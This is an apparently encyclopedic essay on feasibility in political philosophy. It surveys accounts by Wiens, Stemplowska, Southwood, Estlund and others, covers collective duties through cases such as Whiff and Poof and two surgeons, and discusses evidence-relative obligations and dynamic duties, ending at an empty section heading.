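Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, objects that people call things infeasible for many reasons besides logic and physics. For example, the Nigerian president Goodluck Jonathan said that it was not feasible to start an African free trade regime in 2017 because conditions on the continent would prevent it from running smoothly.

Wiens also argues that people can obtain only so much money, technology and institutional capacity, even if nobody can say exactly where these hard limits are. Lawford-Smith can accept some of this, since she treats the absolute limit of a budget as a hard constraint. They disagree more deeply about motives. Wiens points out that even virtuous agents may not try to cooperate if the stakes are high and they have no assurance that others will do the same. He thinks this happened to international economic cooperation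 between the world wars. If we assume that an agent tries, we ignore this obstacle.

Wiens's own account extends the production possibility frontier from economics, which shows the combinations of goods an economy can produce with its labour, capital and raw materials. He adds institutions, abilities and motives to the inputs, and considers every state of affairs people might bring about, not just the production of goods. People can convert some resources into others, for example by using institutions to encourage better motives. They can also invest resources now to have more later, but what they use for one purpose is not available for another. A state of affairs is feasible only if they can reach it with the resources they have or could build up from them. Motives limit what is feasible only when people are incapable of choosing an option, not whenever they prefer a different one.

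*The Concept of Feasibility* raises a problem about how many times Wiens's account allows people to transform their resources. Suppose a policy requires more money, and raising the money requires a change in public opinion. If only one transformation is allowed, the policy counts as infeasible even if both steps are easy. If any number is allowed, very many unrealistic outcomes count as feasible. The second result is less damaging, because Wiens offers only a necessary condition for feasibility, which does not have to exclude everything infeasible.

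### Incentives and knowledge

Stemplowska agrees with Estlund that an easy action does not become infeasible just because someone does not want to do it. But she thinks that defining feasibility by what would happen if people tried makes too many things feasible. The definition leaves out cases where people truly cannot motivate themselves to act, and it gives strange results for large groups. If everyone on earth who can touch their nose tried to do so next Tuesday, they would very probably succeed. By this definition, their all doing so is more feasible than a football team scoring from a planned move, even though billions of people have no way of deciding to do anything together.

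Stemplowska distinguishes unwillingness from inability by defining an action as feasible if some conceivable incentive would make the agent likely to perform it. She provisionally takes "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50%. The incentive could be immortality, even though nobody can offer it. Disgust may make someone unwilling to kiss a frog, but she is able to kiss it if she would do so for a large enough reward. By contrast, someone close to dying of exhaustion may be unable to stay awake whatever anyone promises her.

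Many people would not commit murder for any reward, but that does not show they are unable to. Stemplowska therefore adds that if someone refuses because she thinks an action is wrong, we should consider whether an incentive would work if she did not think it was wrong. *The Concept of Feasibility* replies that people can be just as immovable for other reasons. A stubborn man might turn down every reward for abandoning a project, though he could easily abandon it if he wanted to. Southwood doubts there is a principled reason to set aside people's moral beliefs but not their emotions, unless we have already decided which actions should count as feasible.

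Stemplowska also requires that agents be in a position to know what to do. If pressing a certain stone would open a secret passage, a prisoner who does not know this cannot feasibly escape, even though she could easily press the stone. Similarly, suppose two people in separate rooms cannot communicate and can save a life only by pressing the same one of 1,000 numbered buttons. They might succeed by luck, but saving the life is not feasible for them. When an action takes many people, there must be an incentive for each of them, and each must be able to know at least that her part is needed. This is why the mass nose-touching is infeasible.

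Stemplowska defended the approach again in *The incentives account of feasibility* (2020), where she argued that Estlund's conditional account is too permissive. If she is right and ought implies feasible, some of the requirements he would accept are false.

### Feasible as worth deliberating about

Southwood thinks philosophers cannot settle these disputes by consulting ordinary usage, because competent speakers use "feasible" in too many ways. He looks instead at the purpose of feasibility claims, and argues that people use them to determine which actions are fitting objects of deliberation. For example, someone recovering from a surfing accident might weigh her enjoyment of surfing against its dangers when deciding whether to take it up again. The feasibility of surfing means that she has a decision to make, but it does not give her another reason to surf.

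An action can be a fitting object of deliberation in this sense even if considering it would be foolish or wrong. A father should not deliberate about leaving his screaming toddler in a supermarket, but he could decide to do it and then do it. For the same reason, Southwood rejects accounts on which an outcome is infeasible if achieving it would have unacceptable consequences. An action is infeasible only if the agent's decision cannot settle whether she performs it. This depends on the facts rather than her beliefs. If rescuers are working out how to save ten trapped miners without knowing that the miners are already dead, their deliberation is reasonable, but saving the miners is infeasible.

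As in Southwood's earlier work, an action is infeasible for someone who is incapable of deciding to do it, even if she would easily succeed if she tried. A group action is also infeasible if the members' disagreement cannot be resolved, or if they have no way to make a joint decision.

He does not specify how likely success must be, only that it must be likely enough to make the action a fitting object of deliberation. This threshold may vary with the stakes. He accepts that this leaves his account somewhat empty but argues that it still has definite implications. The account may be of little help to people who disagree about whether a reform is feasible, because they may well also disagree about whether it is a fitting object of deliberation.

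Southwood and Wiens argued in 2016 that something can happen without having been feasible. Suppose a blindfolded player decides to hit the bullseye of a dartboard 100 times in a row, and does. He would almost always have failed after making the same decision, so the decision did not settle the result in the way that deliberation aims to. His success was a fluke, so on Southwood's account it was never feasible.

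By Lawford-Smith's yes-or-no test, anything an action brings about was feasible, since it had some chance of following from that action. She writes that we know the abolition of slavery was feasible because it happened. If Southwood and Wiens are right, we also need to know that it was not a fluke. Abolition probably wasn't, since it happened in many countries, but it is reasonable to ask whether a single success was a fluke when someone cites it as proof that others could do the same.

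An unlikely event need not be a fluke in this sense. The land tax has only a 4.5% chance of coming into force, but if it does, that will not be a fluke, because a parliament that seriously attempted it would succeed nine times out of ten. The argument about flukes depends on Southwood's view of what claims about feasibility are for. Someone who thinks feasibility is just a kind of possibility can say that the dart player did something feasible that nobody should have counted on.

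### The land tax on each account

Suppose the finance minister can offer members' districts a share of the revenue, and that this would raise the chance of a serious attempt from 5% to 50%. The chance that the members try and succeed would then be 45%.

| Account | What feasibility depends on | 5% chance of an attempt | 50% chance of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probability | Overall chance of success | 4.5%, so infeasible on most thresholds | 45%, so it depends on the threshold |
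| Brennan and Southwood | Chance of success if parliament tries | 90%, so feasible | No change |
| Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, yes-or-no test | Compatibility with hard constraints | Not ruled out | No change |
| Lawford-Smith, comparative test | Chance of success given parliament's best action | 90% | No change |
| Wiens | What people can reach with their resources, including motives | Not ruled out if members are capable of choosing it | Better evidence that they are |
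| Stemplowska | Whether some conceivable incentive would make success likely | Feasible if there is one | This incentive falls just short of 50% |
| Southwood | Whether members can settle the matter by deciding | Feasible if they are capable of deciding to | Better evidence that they are |

Several accounts give the same verdict before and after the minister's offer, even though the offer makes the tax ten times as likely. Lawford-Smith can explain this by assessing feasibility for the minister instead of parliament. If making the offer is the best thing he can do, the tax is 45% feasible for him both before and after he makes it. For parliament, the tax was 90% feasible all along.

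On Stemplowska's account, an incentive would have to make an attempt about 56% likely to bring the overall chance of success up to 50%. The minister's offer falls just short of this, but the tax may still be feasible, because a larger reward might be enough. She measures how feasible an action is by its chance of success once the agent tries, so enthusiasm does not make it more feasible. If some incentive would reliably get the members to try, the tax would be 90% feasible by this measure.

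On Wiens's and Southwood's accounts, whether the tax is feasible depends on why an attempt is so unlikely. If the members could vote for the tax but strongly prefer not to, their reluctance would not make it infeasible on either account. The 5% may instead reflect an observer's uncertainty, with a 95% chance that most members are incapable of voting for the tax. If they are incapable, it would be infeasible on Southwood's account, and on Wiens's too unless they could change their motives with the resources they have.

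### Choosing what to hold fixed

*The Concept of Feasibility* argues that no single definition is correct. Whether participatory democracy is feasible, for example, depends on what we hold fixed. It may be infeasible given current public opinion and the present party system, but feasible given only the deeper facts of human nature. What we should hold fixed depends on the decision we face. A small party should probably take public opinion as given when deciding whether to form a coalition in parliament, but not when deciding whether to campaign to change public opinion.

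Carey also thinks one definition is not enough, because people use feasibility claims to assign blame, make predictions and compare options, as well as to decide what to deliberate about. If two policies would achieve the same goal, we have a reason to choose the more feasible one. This seems right, though Southwood could reply that the reason is its greater chance of success, which he does not equate with feasibility. *Making sense of feasibility constraints* argues that philosophers should start from the perspective of the agent who must act. It criticises Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's account and Wiens's for describing constraints from an outsider's point of view, which gives the agent little guidance.

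In *Political Feasibility is Political*, Spiekermann argues that choosing what to hold fixed is itself a political decision. He accepts that an individual has no obligation to do something at a particular time if she cannot do it then. But he thinks "ought implies can" does not apply to political theories, which are usually about what groups and institutions could achieve over long periods. When people use the principle to reject such a theory, they present a political judgement as though it were a conceptual truth.

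Brennan and Southwood would disagree about groups, since they apply the principle to governments and companies. If a government is an agent that can do some things this year and not others, the principle seems to apply to what it ought to do this year. But Spiekermann's main demand, that theorists state what they hold fixed and give reasons for it, does not depend on this point. The reasons may be empirical, such as evidence that people are not perfectly rational, or normative, as when liberals do not want to make very demanding assumptions about human psychology.

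When politicians call a policy infeasible, it is reasonable to ask them what stands in the way. A minister who calls a land tax infeasible may mean that his party would split over it, or that the state has no register of who owns which land. Voters cannot judge his claim until they know which he means, and if the problem is the missing register, they can ask why he has not funded one.

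## What individuals owe when only a group can act

A parliament reluctant to introduce a land tax can still vote on it, but many outcomes depend on people who have no procedure for deciding together and may never have met. The lifeguard and the bystander on the pier, for example, can launch the boat only together. If they both stand and watch while the swimmer drowns, it seems that somebody failed to do something they ought to have done. But if ought implies can, neither of them had an obligation to launch the boat, because neither could launch it alone. Together they could have launched it, but a pair of strangers does not seem to be the kind of thing that can have obligations.

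In a 1970 article, Virginia Held asked whether a random collection of individuals can be morally responsible. In one of her examples, subway passengers watch one passenger attack another, although together they could stop the attack. Held thought that strangers can be responsible for failing to act together if any reasonable person would see what they should do. If it isn't obvious, they may still be responsible for failing to organise themselves into a group that could decide what to do.

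Schmid, in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, argues that we can blame strangers collectively if they had the right sort of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together. He thinks this knowledge matters more to collective agency than organisation does. That seems right in the pier case, where both people can see the boat and know how to launch one. But if people know what they should do together and also know that the others will not do it, it is much less clear what each of them should do.

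### Whiff and Poof

Donald Regan, a defender of utilitarianism, devised an example that isolates this difficulty. Whiff and Poof each have a button, and neither can influence whether the other pushes. The value of the outcome depends on both of them:

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither pushes. Given what the other did, Whiff and Poof each did the best they could, because pushing alone would have reduced the value from 6 to 0. Both therefore satisfied act utilitarianism, which requires each person to do whatever has the best consequences in their actual circumstances, including what other people do. But together they could have achieved 10. *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, a blog post about Regan's theory, describes them as having fallen into a bad equilibrium.

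They would also have satisfied act utilitarianism if they had both pushed. Regan argued that whenever a group achieves the best outcome it can, every member has done the best she could given what the others did. But the case of Whiff and Poof shows that a group can do much worse than it could have even when no member could have done better given what the others did.

J. L. Mackie thought that two well-informed people of goodwill would both push if each knew this about the other. That prediction is probably right, but Regan answered that it does not show that act utilitarianism requires Whiff to push. If Poof fails to push for any reason, Whiff does best by not pushing either, even if it was reasonable to expect Poof to push.

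Regan proposed that each person should instead find out who else is willing and able to cooperate, and then do her part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave. If Whiff and Poof both follow this procedure successfully, they both push. If Poof is unwilling, Whiff should not push, which secures the 6. So if neither pushes, at least one of them has failed to follow the procedure, whereas act utilitarianism could not establish that either had failed.

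Regan deliberately left the procedure's practical difficulties out of his proof. Finding out who is willing takes time, and Whiff may have no way to find out about Poof at all. In *Doing Our “Best”?*, Hayward draws a different lesson from such problems. He thinks utilitarians should recognise both individual reasons and "team-reasons" as fundamental, and he accepts that they then need a way to reconcile the two. For example, Whiff has a team-reason to push, but if she knows that Poof won't, acting on it would be disastrous.

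### Whether unwilling people can act together

A group's inability might excuse its members, so it matters how the group's abilities depend on theirs. Estlund proposed the ability bridge principle, that a group can meet a standard only if each member can do whatever the group would need from her. The lifeguard and the bystander cannot launch the boat if the bystander's arms are broken. But his refusal to help would not make them unable to launch it, because on Estlund's account a person can do something even if he is certain never to try.

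Southwood suggests a parallel principle for feasibility, by which he means what people can bring themselves to do. Under this principle, an outcome is feasible for a group only if every member whose action is needed can bring themselves to act. If the bystander were too terrified of boats to touch one, the rescue would be infeasible for the pair, even if the lifeguard were eager to start.

Both principles state only a necessary condition, so they can show that a group is unable to do something but not that it is able. In Stemplowska's case of the 1,000 numbered buttons, each of two people can press any button, but they have almost no chance of pressing the same one.

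Estlund's own test case concerns two doctors, Slice and Patch. A patient will die painlessly unless Slice operates and Patch stitches the wound. If Slice operates and nobody stitches, the patient will die in agony. Stitching a patient who has no wound would only hurt him. Both doctors go golfing, and neither would have done her part even if the other had. The outcomes rank in the same order as Regan's, with cooperation best, joint inaction in the middle and acting alone worst.

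Slice is right not to cut, because Patch will not stitch, and Patch is right to stay away, because there will be no wound. Yet the doctors seem to have wronged the patient, and Estlund (2020), in *Replies to critics*, says this impression is hard to justify philosophically. Three claims conflict: that it is morally wrong for the patient to die like this, that every moral wrong involves someone failing to meet an obligation, and that neither doctor failed to meet one.

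Stemplowska gives up the claim that it is morally wrong for the patient to die like this. She assumes that the doctors cannot communicate and that each has good reason to expect the other to be absent. Saving the patient, she argues, is then no more feasible than finding the matching button. We may condemn a doctor who is pleased about the death or doesn't regret it, but we are then condemning her attitude, not her failure to operate.

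Estlund replies that the people with the buttons do not know what to do, whereas each doctor knows where to cut or stitch. If both doctors tried, they would succeed. He compares each doctor to a musician whose partner will not turn up for a duet. She still knows her part and can play it. If she played in the faint hope that her partner was behind the curtain, and he was, they would play the duet together.

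The doctors do differ from the button-pressers, but the comparison with a duet makes the doctors' position look easier than it is. A musician who plays alone only wastes a few minutes. Estlund accepts that if each doctor acted on the off chance that the other would too, they would save the patient and both would be blameworthy. So while neither can learn what the other intends, they can save him only if each takes a risk she ought not to take. It seems doubtful that they have a duty to save him this way, even if they are able to.

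In practice, Slice could usually telephone Patch, and Stemplowska agrees that this would matter. If Slice had a way to bring Patch to the operating table, or good reason to expect him there, going golfing would violate an obligation relative to her evidence, even if Patch went golfing too. The puzzle is hardest when the doctors cannot communicate, or when each would refuse to operate whatever the other said.

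### Who has the duty

Bill Wringe holds that the group itself can have a duty, even if it is not an agent. One objection is that only agents can understand a duty and act on it. Wringe answers by distinguishing the bearer of an obligation from the people to whom it is addressed. The pair on the pier has the obligation to rescue the swimmer, but that obligation is addressed to the lifeguard and the bystander, who can understand it and act.

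This gives the swimmer a complaint about the rescue itself, but it leaves open what each person on the pier has to do. In *Feasibility Constraints for Political Theories*, Lawford-Smith (2010) considers several views of what a group's obligation implies for its members. They might have no obligations of their own, each might have the same obligation as the group, or each might have a share of it. If the lifeguard had the same obligation as the pair, she would be obligated to do something she cannot do alone. A share is more plausible, but half a launch does not help the swimmer, so the lifeguard's share has to depend somehow on whether the bystander does his.

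Anne Schwenkenbecher and Felix Pinkert think the individuals have the duty jointly, much as two people can own a house together without forming a company. This view avoids attributing a duty to a group that is not an agent. Pinkert argues that people can have such a duty without being organised, as long as they are jointly able to do what it requires. Schwenkenbecher emphasises that they must be able to think of the problem as one for them to solve together. The lifeguard and the bystander easily meet both conditions. A thousand strangers who could end a famine only by dividing up hundreds of different tasks probably don't, at least until somebody organises them.

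In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013), Stephanie Collins denies that unorganised people have any duty as a group or jointly. She thinks a group must be able to make decisions before it can have duties. Instead, each stranger has a duty to take steps towards forming such a group, which Collins calls a collectivization duty. The steps should be responsive, meaning that each person adapts what she does to how the others react. For example, the lifeguard might shout to the bystander to take the other side of the boat. If he comes over and agrees to follow her instructions, they have a simple way of making decisions, and the resulting group can have a duty to rescue the swimmer.

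A critic can object that two people who could save a swimmer together don't need to make decisions as a group. If both ran to a boat and launched it without a word, nobody would think they had neglected an obligation. Collins could answer that the point of organising is to get the swimmer out of the water, so the duty to organise lapses once they can manage without it. But then the duty to organise seems to derive from the importance of the rescue, as defenders of joint duties claim. Those defenders can accept that people often have to organise, and disagree with Collins only about whether anyone is obligated to rescue the swimmer before they have organised.

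Slice and Patch could also each justify not organising by saying that it would be pointless to telephone the other, who would refuse. Collins can reject this reasoning because her condition concerns what would happen if all of them took steps, not if only one did. If both doctors had tried to arrange the operation, it would have taken place, so each had a duty to try and failed to meet it.

This is an advantage of her account. Calling someone who will refuse may be futile, but it does no harm, whereas cutting the patient open alone does. Slice can also seldom be certain of the answer before she calls. The account is less helpful for Whiff and Poof, who have no steps to take if they cannot communicate. Regan's theory at least explains what is wrong with a person in that position who would be unwilling to push even if she knew the other would.

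Pinkert makes a related proposal that a person should do what has the best consequences given what others do, and should also be willing to cooperate if they did. Slice and Patch both fail this test, since neither would have done her part if the other had. Stemplowska could reply that this is again a criticism of their attitudes, not of what they did.

Suppose instead that both doctors are eager to operate, but a hospital clerk wrongly tells each that the other has refused, and neither can check. The patient still dies, but few people would say that the doctors wronged him. This suggests that much of what seemed wrong in the original case was the doctors' unwillingness to operate. A patient who needs an operation has a serious complaint against a doctor who would not have performed it under any circumstances, so this unwillingness is more than a private defect of character.

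Estlund's own solution in *Utopophobia* is to deny that every moral wrong involves an agent who fails to meet an obligation. He describes a "plural requirement": Patch is obligated to stitch if Slice cuts, Slice is obligated to cut if Patch will stitch, and it ought to be the case that Slice cuts and Patch stitches. No individual or group has this requirement as its own obligation. When both doctors go golfing, neither conditional obligation applies, so the only wrong is that the cutting and stitching that ought to happen do not.

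That may be enough for Estlund, who wants to explain how a society can be unjust even if it is not an agent and none of its members could improve it alone. It works less well for the patient's case, because the death then sounds regrettable but not wrong, like Luckless Larry's bad luck. Estlund would need to explain why the third part of the requirement expresses something stronger.

### When the others refuse

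Suppose Slice has changed her mind and is at the hospital, but Patch refuses to leave the golf course. If Slice's duty were simply to do her share, she would have to cut. That would cause the patient a much worse death and save nobody, so no acceptable account of her duty can require it. For the same reason, Whiff should not push alone. Wringe, Schwenkenbecher and Pinkert can all avoid these results, but only if a member's duty to contribute depends on whether enough others will contribute too.

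The lifeguard achieves nothing by heaving at the boat alone, but she harms no one either. If a child were also in difficulty close to the shore, where she could wade out to help, the child might drown while she was busy with the boat. A futile effort can therefore do harm if it takes the place of something useful.

Acting first makes more sense when the others might still join in. If Whiff thinks that Poof will push with probability *p*, the expected value of pushing is 10*p* and the expected value of not pushing is 6(1 − *p*), so pushing is better when *p* is greater than 3/8. Slice would need to be far more confident before picking up a scalpel, because the harm of acting alone is much greater relative to the benefit of success. The lifeguard needs very little confidence to put her hands on the boat for a moment, and doing so may prompt the bystander to help.

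She could also stand ready, by staying near the boat and making it clear that she will launch it as soon as he comes. This takes little effort and keeps the rescue possible if he changes his mind. Pinkert's requirement of willingness also most naturally implies it. But two people who both stand ready may each wait for the other to begin, so the lifeguard also has to tell the bystander that she is willing and ask him to help.

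All the main accounts give her some reason to try to persuade him. On Collins's account, she is obligated to take steps like this. If the pair has the duty, or the two of them have it jointly, persuading him is her best way of getting it fulfilled. Act utilitarianism requires it too, because her circumstances include how he would respond if she asked. But if he has understood her and refused twice, a third appeal will probably fail, and the swimmer and the child are running out of time.

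She should then do whatever is best without him, which is to wade out to the child. Regan's second step gives the same result, since the lifeguard is the only person willing to cooperate. Similarly, Slice should leave the patient uncut, make him comfortable and look for another surgeon who can stitch. In *Prime Justice*, Estlund argues that standards for responding to other people's wrongdoing are secondary to standards that make no allowance for it. That seems right here. Slice's decision not to operate does not show that the patient did not need an operation, or that Patch had no reason to come.

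Even when she has done all this, the accounts disagree about what went wrong. If the pair had the duty, a group the lifeguard belongs to failed to fulfil it. She is not to blame, but it would be slightly odd for her to say that the failure had nothing to do with her. According to Collins, no group capable of having the duty ever existed, and only the bystander failed, by not responding when she called. The swimmer's family might find this too weak a description of what he did, since their complaint is not that he declined to join a group. Collins can reply that joining mattered only because a man was drowning, so refusing to join was as serious as refusing to help save him.

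The lifeguard is entitled to treat the bystander's refusal as a fact when she decides what to do, but the bystander, like the Pecunian voter, is not. If he says he had no duty because the lifeguard couldn't launch the boat without him, he is citing an inability he could have removed by walking over to her.

In larger groups, the willing members may be able to produce the benefit without the rest. Regan imagines 100 people who can produce a benefit worth 110 units if at least 60 of them take part. Participants beyond the 60 needed add nothing, and anyone who stays out can do one unit of good on her own. Some utilitarians, including Peter Singer, have suggested that each participant should count an equal share of the benefit as the result of her own action. If 99 people are already taking part, the last person would count 1.1 units as hers if she joined, more than the one unit she could produce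 elsewhere. By this reasoning she should join, although she would add nothing and the one unit would be lost.

The same reasoning can also lead people to stay out when they are needed. Suppose that the benefit is worth only 50 units and that 59 people are irrevocably committed. One more participant would count her share as a sixtieth of 50, or about 0.83 units. She would conclude that she should work on her own, although joining would secure all 50 units. A willing member should therefore consider what difference her joining would make, given what the others will do, rather than how large her share would be.

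Whether she should join, recruit or leave also depends on how many others are willing. In the original version, the benefit is worth 110 units. If 70 people are willing, they can go ahead without persuading anyone, and the ten who aren't needed would do more good elsewhere. If only 20 are willing and nobody else can be persuaded, they should each do their separate unit of good instead. If 59 are willing, it is well worth trying to persuade one more person before any of them gives up, because that would raise the total from about 60 units to 110.

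## Mistaken beliefs about feasibility and the duty to widen it

Suppose 59 of the 100 people in Regan's example are willing to take part, one too few to produce the benefit, but one of the 59 has good evidence that only 20 are willing. She concludes that the group can't produce the benefit and leaves to do one unit of good on her own, when she could have tried to recruit a sixtieth person.

If she learned the truth, what she ought to do given her evidence would change, because recruiting would look worthwhile. She would also be more open to blame if she left anyway, since she could no longer plead ignorance. But her learning how many people are willing would not make any of them more willing, so it would not by itself change what the group can do. Shared beliefs can change what a group can do when people will join only if they expect others to.

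### Three drugs

An evidence-relative ought depends on the evidence available to the agent, unlike Vranas's objective obligations. Kiesewetter (2011), in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, uses Frank Jackson's 1991 case to show why the difference matters. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which.

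It seems obvious that Jill ought to give drug A. Suppose that a complete cure is worth 10 units, relief is worth 8, and John's death is worth −1,000. Giving A has an expected value of about 8, while giving either B or C has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −495. But if what Jill ought to do depends on all the facts, she ought to give whichever of B and C is the cure, so she knows that A is not what she objectively ought to give.

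Objectivists, who think that "ought" depends on all the facts, usually reply that Jill would be to blame for giving anything except A, but that this does not mean she ought to give A. Kiesewetter objects that this gives her no guidance and may even misguide her. Rational people intend to do what they believe they ought to do, so if Jill believes that she ought not to give A, she will have to gamble with John's life to cure his skin condition. This is a strong objection to using the objective ought to make decisions, but not to using it for other purposes, such as saying afterwards which drug would have been best.

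Evidence also differs from belief. Kiesewetter rejects the view that what people ought to do depends on what they actually believe, because they could then escape an obligation by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth. He thinks of a person's evidence as the facts she would take into account if she used her rational capacities properly.

Evidence about what someone can do may be misleading too. Suppose Jill has every reason to think there is some of drug A in the cupboard, but a thief took it last night. On her evidence she ought to give John drug A, although she can't. Kiesewetter notes that this conflicts with "ought implies can" and mentions two ways to avoid the conflict. We could consider only the options Jill really has, or we could say that what she ought to do is intend to give A. The second suits politics fairly well, because people in politics mostly decide what to attempt and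 don't control whether they succeed.

### Being wrong about a reform

Suppose Rosa runs a trade union and wants parliament to guarantee paid sick leave. Most members of parliament would vote for it if a union asked them to. But none of them has said so, and the polls, their speeches and her conversations with them suggest that they would refuse. Given all the facts, Rosa ought to ask, but given her evidence, she ought to spend the union's money on something else, and nobody could reasonably blame her for doing so.

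Now suppose newspapers have been reporting for months that members of parliament are changing their minds, but Rosa still holds the opinion she formed ten years ago. She has the same false belief as before, but this time she ought to ask even if we judge by her evidence, and she is probably to blame if she does not.

Rosa could also be too optimistic. Suppose she has excellent evidence that the law will pass, but the president has secretly decided to veto it and nothing would change his mind. She cannot bring the law about, so if ought implies can, she has no objective obligation to do so. On her evidence, she still ought to campaign for it, which she can do. She may regret the expense when the campaign fails, but she has no reason to blame herself. Her members could fairly complain if she had ignored repeated warnings about the veto.

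A person can be obligated to try even when success is very unlikely. Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, imagines that a psychopath will kill a man's son unless the man draws the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck on the first try. It would be odd to say that he is obligated to draw the jack, since he has one chance in 52, but he clearly ought to pick a card. Rosa therefore cannot justify doing nothing merely by showing that a campaign would probably fail. Unlike the father, though, she has other uses for the resources the attempt would take.

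Overestimating and underestimating what is feasible both do damage. Southwood cites the failed Marxist experiments of the twentieth century as an example of what happens when people ignore how institutions and human motives work. He also warns that misguided ideas about feasibility lead people to settle for less than they should. People often discover that they were too optimistic when an attempt fails. Excessive pessimism may be harder to correct, because it stops people from making the attempt that would show they were wrong.

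People sometimes say they cannot do something when they have hardly tried. Lichtenberg (2010), in *Oughts and Cans*, admits that she has never come close to running an eight-minute mile. But she has never trained for it, so her record is poor evidence of what she can do, and she thinks she could almost certainly do it if it became important to her.

A failed attempt can also mislead people about what is feasible. People often say the socialist ideal is dead because central planning was inefficient and oppressive. Gilabert replies that central planning is only one way to put socialist principles into practice. Another is market socialism, in which every citizen receives an equal number of coupons to invest in firms and collects the dividends. He is right that a single failure does not show the principles are unworkable. But if several quite different designs had failed, it would be reasonable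 to expect the next one to fail too.

### When there is a duty to find out

If what Jill ought to do depends on her evidence, she may seem to have no need to look for more, because her present evidence already favours drug A. Kiesewetter regards this as one of the most serious problems for his view. Advice raises a related problem. A colleague who knows that C is the cure will naturally tell Jill that she ought to give C, and this advice does not sound false, even though her own evidence favours A.

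His solution relies on the role of time in claims about what people ought to do. Suppose a laboratory can tell B from C by tomorrow, and John's complaint can wait until then. On today's evidence, Jill ought to send the drugs to the laboratory. What she ought to give John tomorrow will depend on the result. If he needed treatment within minutes, she would have to act on what she already knew.

We can roughly estimate the value to Rosa of better information. Suppose a campaign for sick leave would cost her union 20 units. She thinks there is a 40% chance it would produce an expected gain of 40 and a 60% chance it would achieve nothing. On average it would gain 0.4 × 40 = 16 units, less than the 20 it would cost, so on her present evidence she ought not to campaign.

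But suppose she could learn which of the two is true from a survey of members of parliament, which would cost her 2 units. If the result was favourable, she would campaign and come out 20 units ahead, before subtracting the cost of the survey. If it was unfavourable, she would not campaign. The survey is therefore worth 0.4 × 20 = 8 units to her, or 6 after she has paid for it. She ought to find out whether a campaign would work, even though she ought not to start one yet.

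This reason to inquire disappears if the survey would cost more than 8 units, arrive too late, or make no difference to what she did. Her position also matters. A minister with a staff of civil servants can usually learn more, and more easily, than a voter can, and more people suffer if he is wrong, so he has less excuse for guessing.

Gilabert treats ignorance as a soft constraint that people may have a duty to overcome. He cites Elinor Ostrom's work on how social science can help people manage shared resources. He also points out that people may not know how much harm present arrangements will do or whether those arrangements will last. So someone who rejects a reform because its effects are uncertain may be choosing a course whose effects are also uncertain.

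### Convenient pessimism

Lichtenberg warns that if ordinary human capacities limit what morality requires, people may look for depressing psychological studies of human benevolence in the hope of being excused. Beliefs about reform can be convenient in the same way. An employer who would have to pay for his workers' sick leave under a proposed law may accept one discouraging poll as proof that it will never pass, but want five encouraging ones before he believes that it might.

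He cannot escape an evidence-relative obligation by refusing to believe the evidence he has. It is harder to say what he ought to do if he stops reading newspapers to avoid the encouraging polls. On the little evidence he has left, he may have no obligation to support the law. But he broke an obligation not to cut himself off from the evidence, much as the debtor did wrong by gambling away her money. Philosophers who disagree about whether the debtor's original obligation survived could disagree in the same way about his, but he is to blame on either view.

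The employer may also turn out to be right that the law never had any chance, in which case his support would have achieved nothing. He is still to blame for making sure he would not find out. He is like the man in Vranas's example who, unaware of the sharks, decided not to rescue a child. So the employer can't fully defend himself by showing afterwards that the law was impossible.

Still, a belief is not false just because it is convenient. The employer's critics have to look at the polls as well as his motives. Rosa has motives too, since she may enjoy leading campaigns and want to believe that they work.

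How much blame someone deserves also depends on how she came to be pessimistic. Gilabert thinks many people in capitalist societies mistake some changeable arrangements for fixed facts. One of his examples is the belief that self-respect comes from winning competitions for status. A person who has never heard anyone question such a belief seems much less blameworthy than one who benefits from it and has ignored several opportunities to check it.

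### Making a goal more feasible

Someone who correctly believes that a goal is infeasible now may still have a duty to make it more feasible. Lichtenberg suggests that when people call a change politically impossible, they are predicting how groups will behave given their current attitudes and incentives. The prediction may be accurate, but attitudes and incentives can change. Gilabert uses the term "dynamic duty" for a duty to change present circumstances so that a goal becomes achievable, or more achievable, later.

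Such duties fit the principle that ought implies can, because an agent only has to take steps she can take now. Gilabert gives the historical example of workers who campaigned for the vote and then used it to press for minimum pay, limits on working hours and safer workplaces. He adds that agents may sometimes have a dynamic duty to make themselves less powerful, for example by eliminating their nuclear weapons.

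Someone could object that those workplace reforms were feasible all along, since workers could get them in two steps. Gilabert thinks this disagreement is only about terminology. That seems right when it comes to what the workers should do, since either way they should start by campaigning for the vote. But because "feasible" can be used in both ways, anyone who calls a reform infeasible should specify a time frame.

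People can also have dynamic duties concerning their own weaknesses. Gilabert imagines Celeste, who has led a political party for a very long time. She is more talented than Delia, who would succeed her, but far more likely to become corrupt. Like Professor Procrastinate, she could do the most good by staying and performing well, but she has reason to predict that she won't. Even if she ought to step down, she could also seek help in resisting corruption and work to change the party's rules to discourage it.

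Rosa's campaign shows how a dynamic duty can be worth fulfilling even when success remains unlikely. Suppose the sick leave law would be worth 1,000 units, and the campaign raises its chance of passing from 1% to 5%. The law's expected value then rises from 10 units to 50. This is the gain of 40 that Rosa hoped for, and it leaves 20 after subtracting the cost of the campaign. The law still has a 95% chance of failing, so its failure would not show that the campaign was a mistake.

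The value of Rosa's effort depends on how much it raises the chance of success, not on how high that chance already is. Suppose another reform is also worth 1,000 units and already has a 60% chance of passing. If the same 20 units would raise that chance only to 61%, the expected gain would be only 10 units, so Rosa should spend the 20 units on sick leave, even though it is much less likely to pass.

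However, the calculation is sensitive to small errors. At a cost of 20 units, the campaign is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by at least two percentage points. If it raised the chance only from 1% to 2%, it would cost 10 units more than it gained, and it would be very hard to tell in advance which estimate was right. Even a campaign worth its cost need not be a duty, because Rosa might do more good by spending the money another way.

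When people cannot assign probabilities, Gilabert suggests that they might choose the course whose worst possible outcome is least bad if the stakes are extremely high. If the stakes are low, it may be appropriate to choose the course with the best possible outcome and accept the risk.

### Objections to dynamic duties

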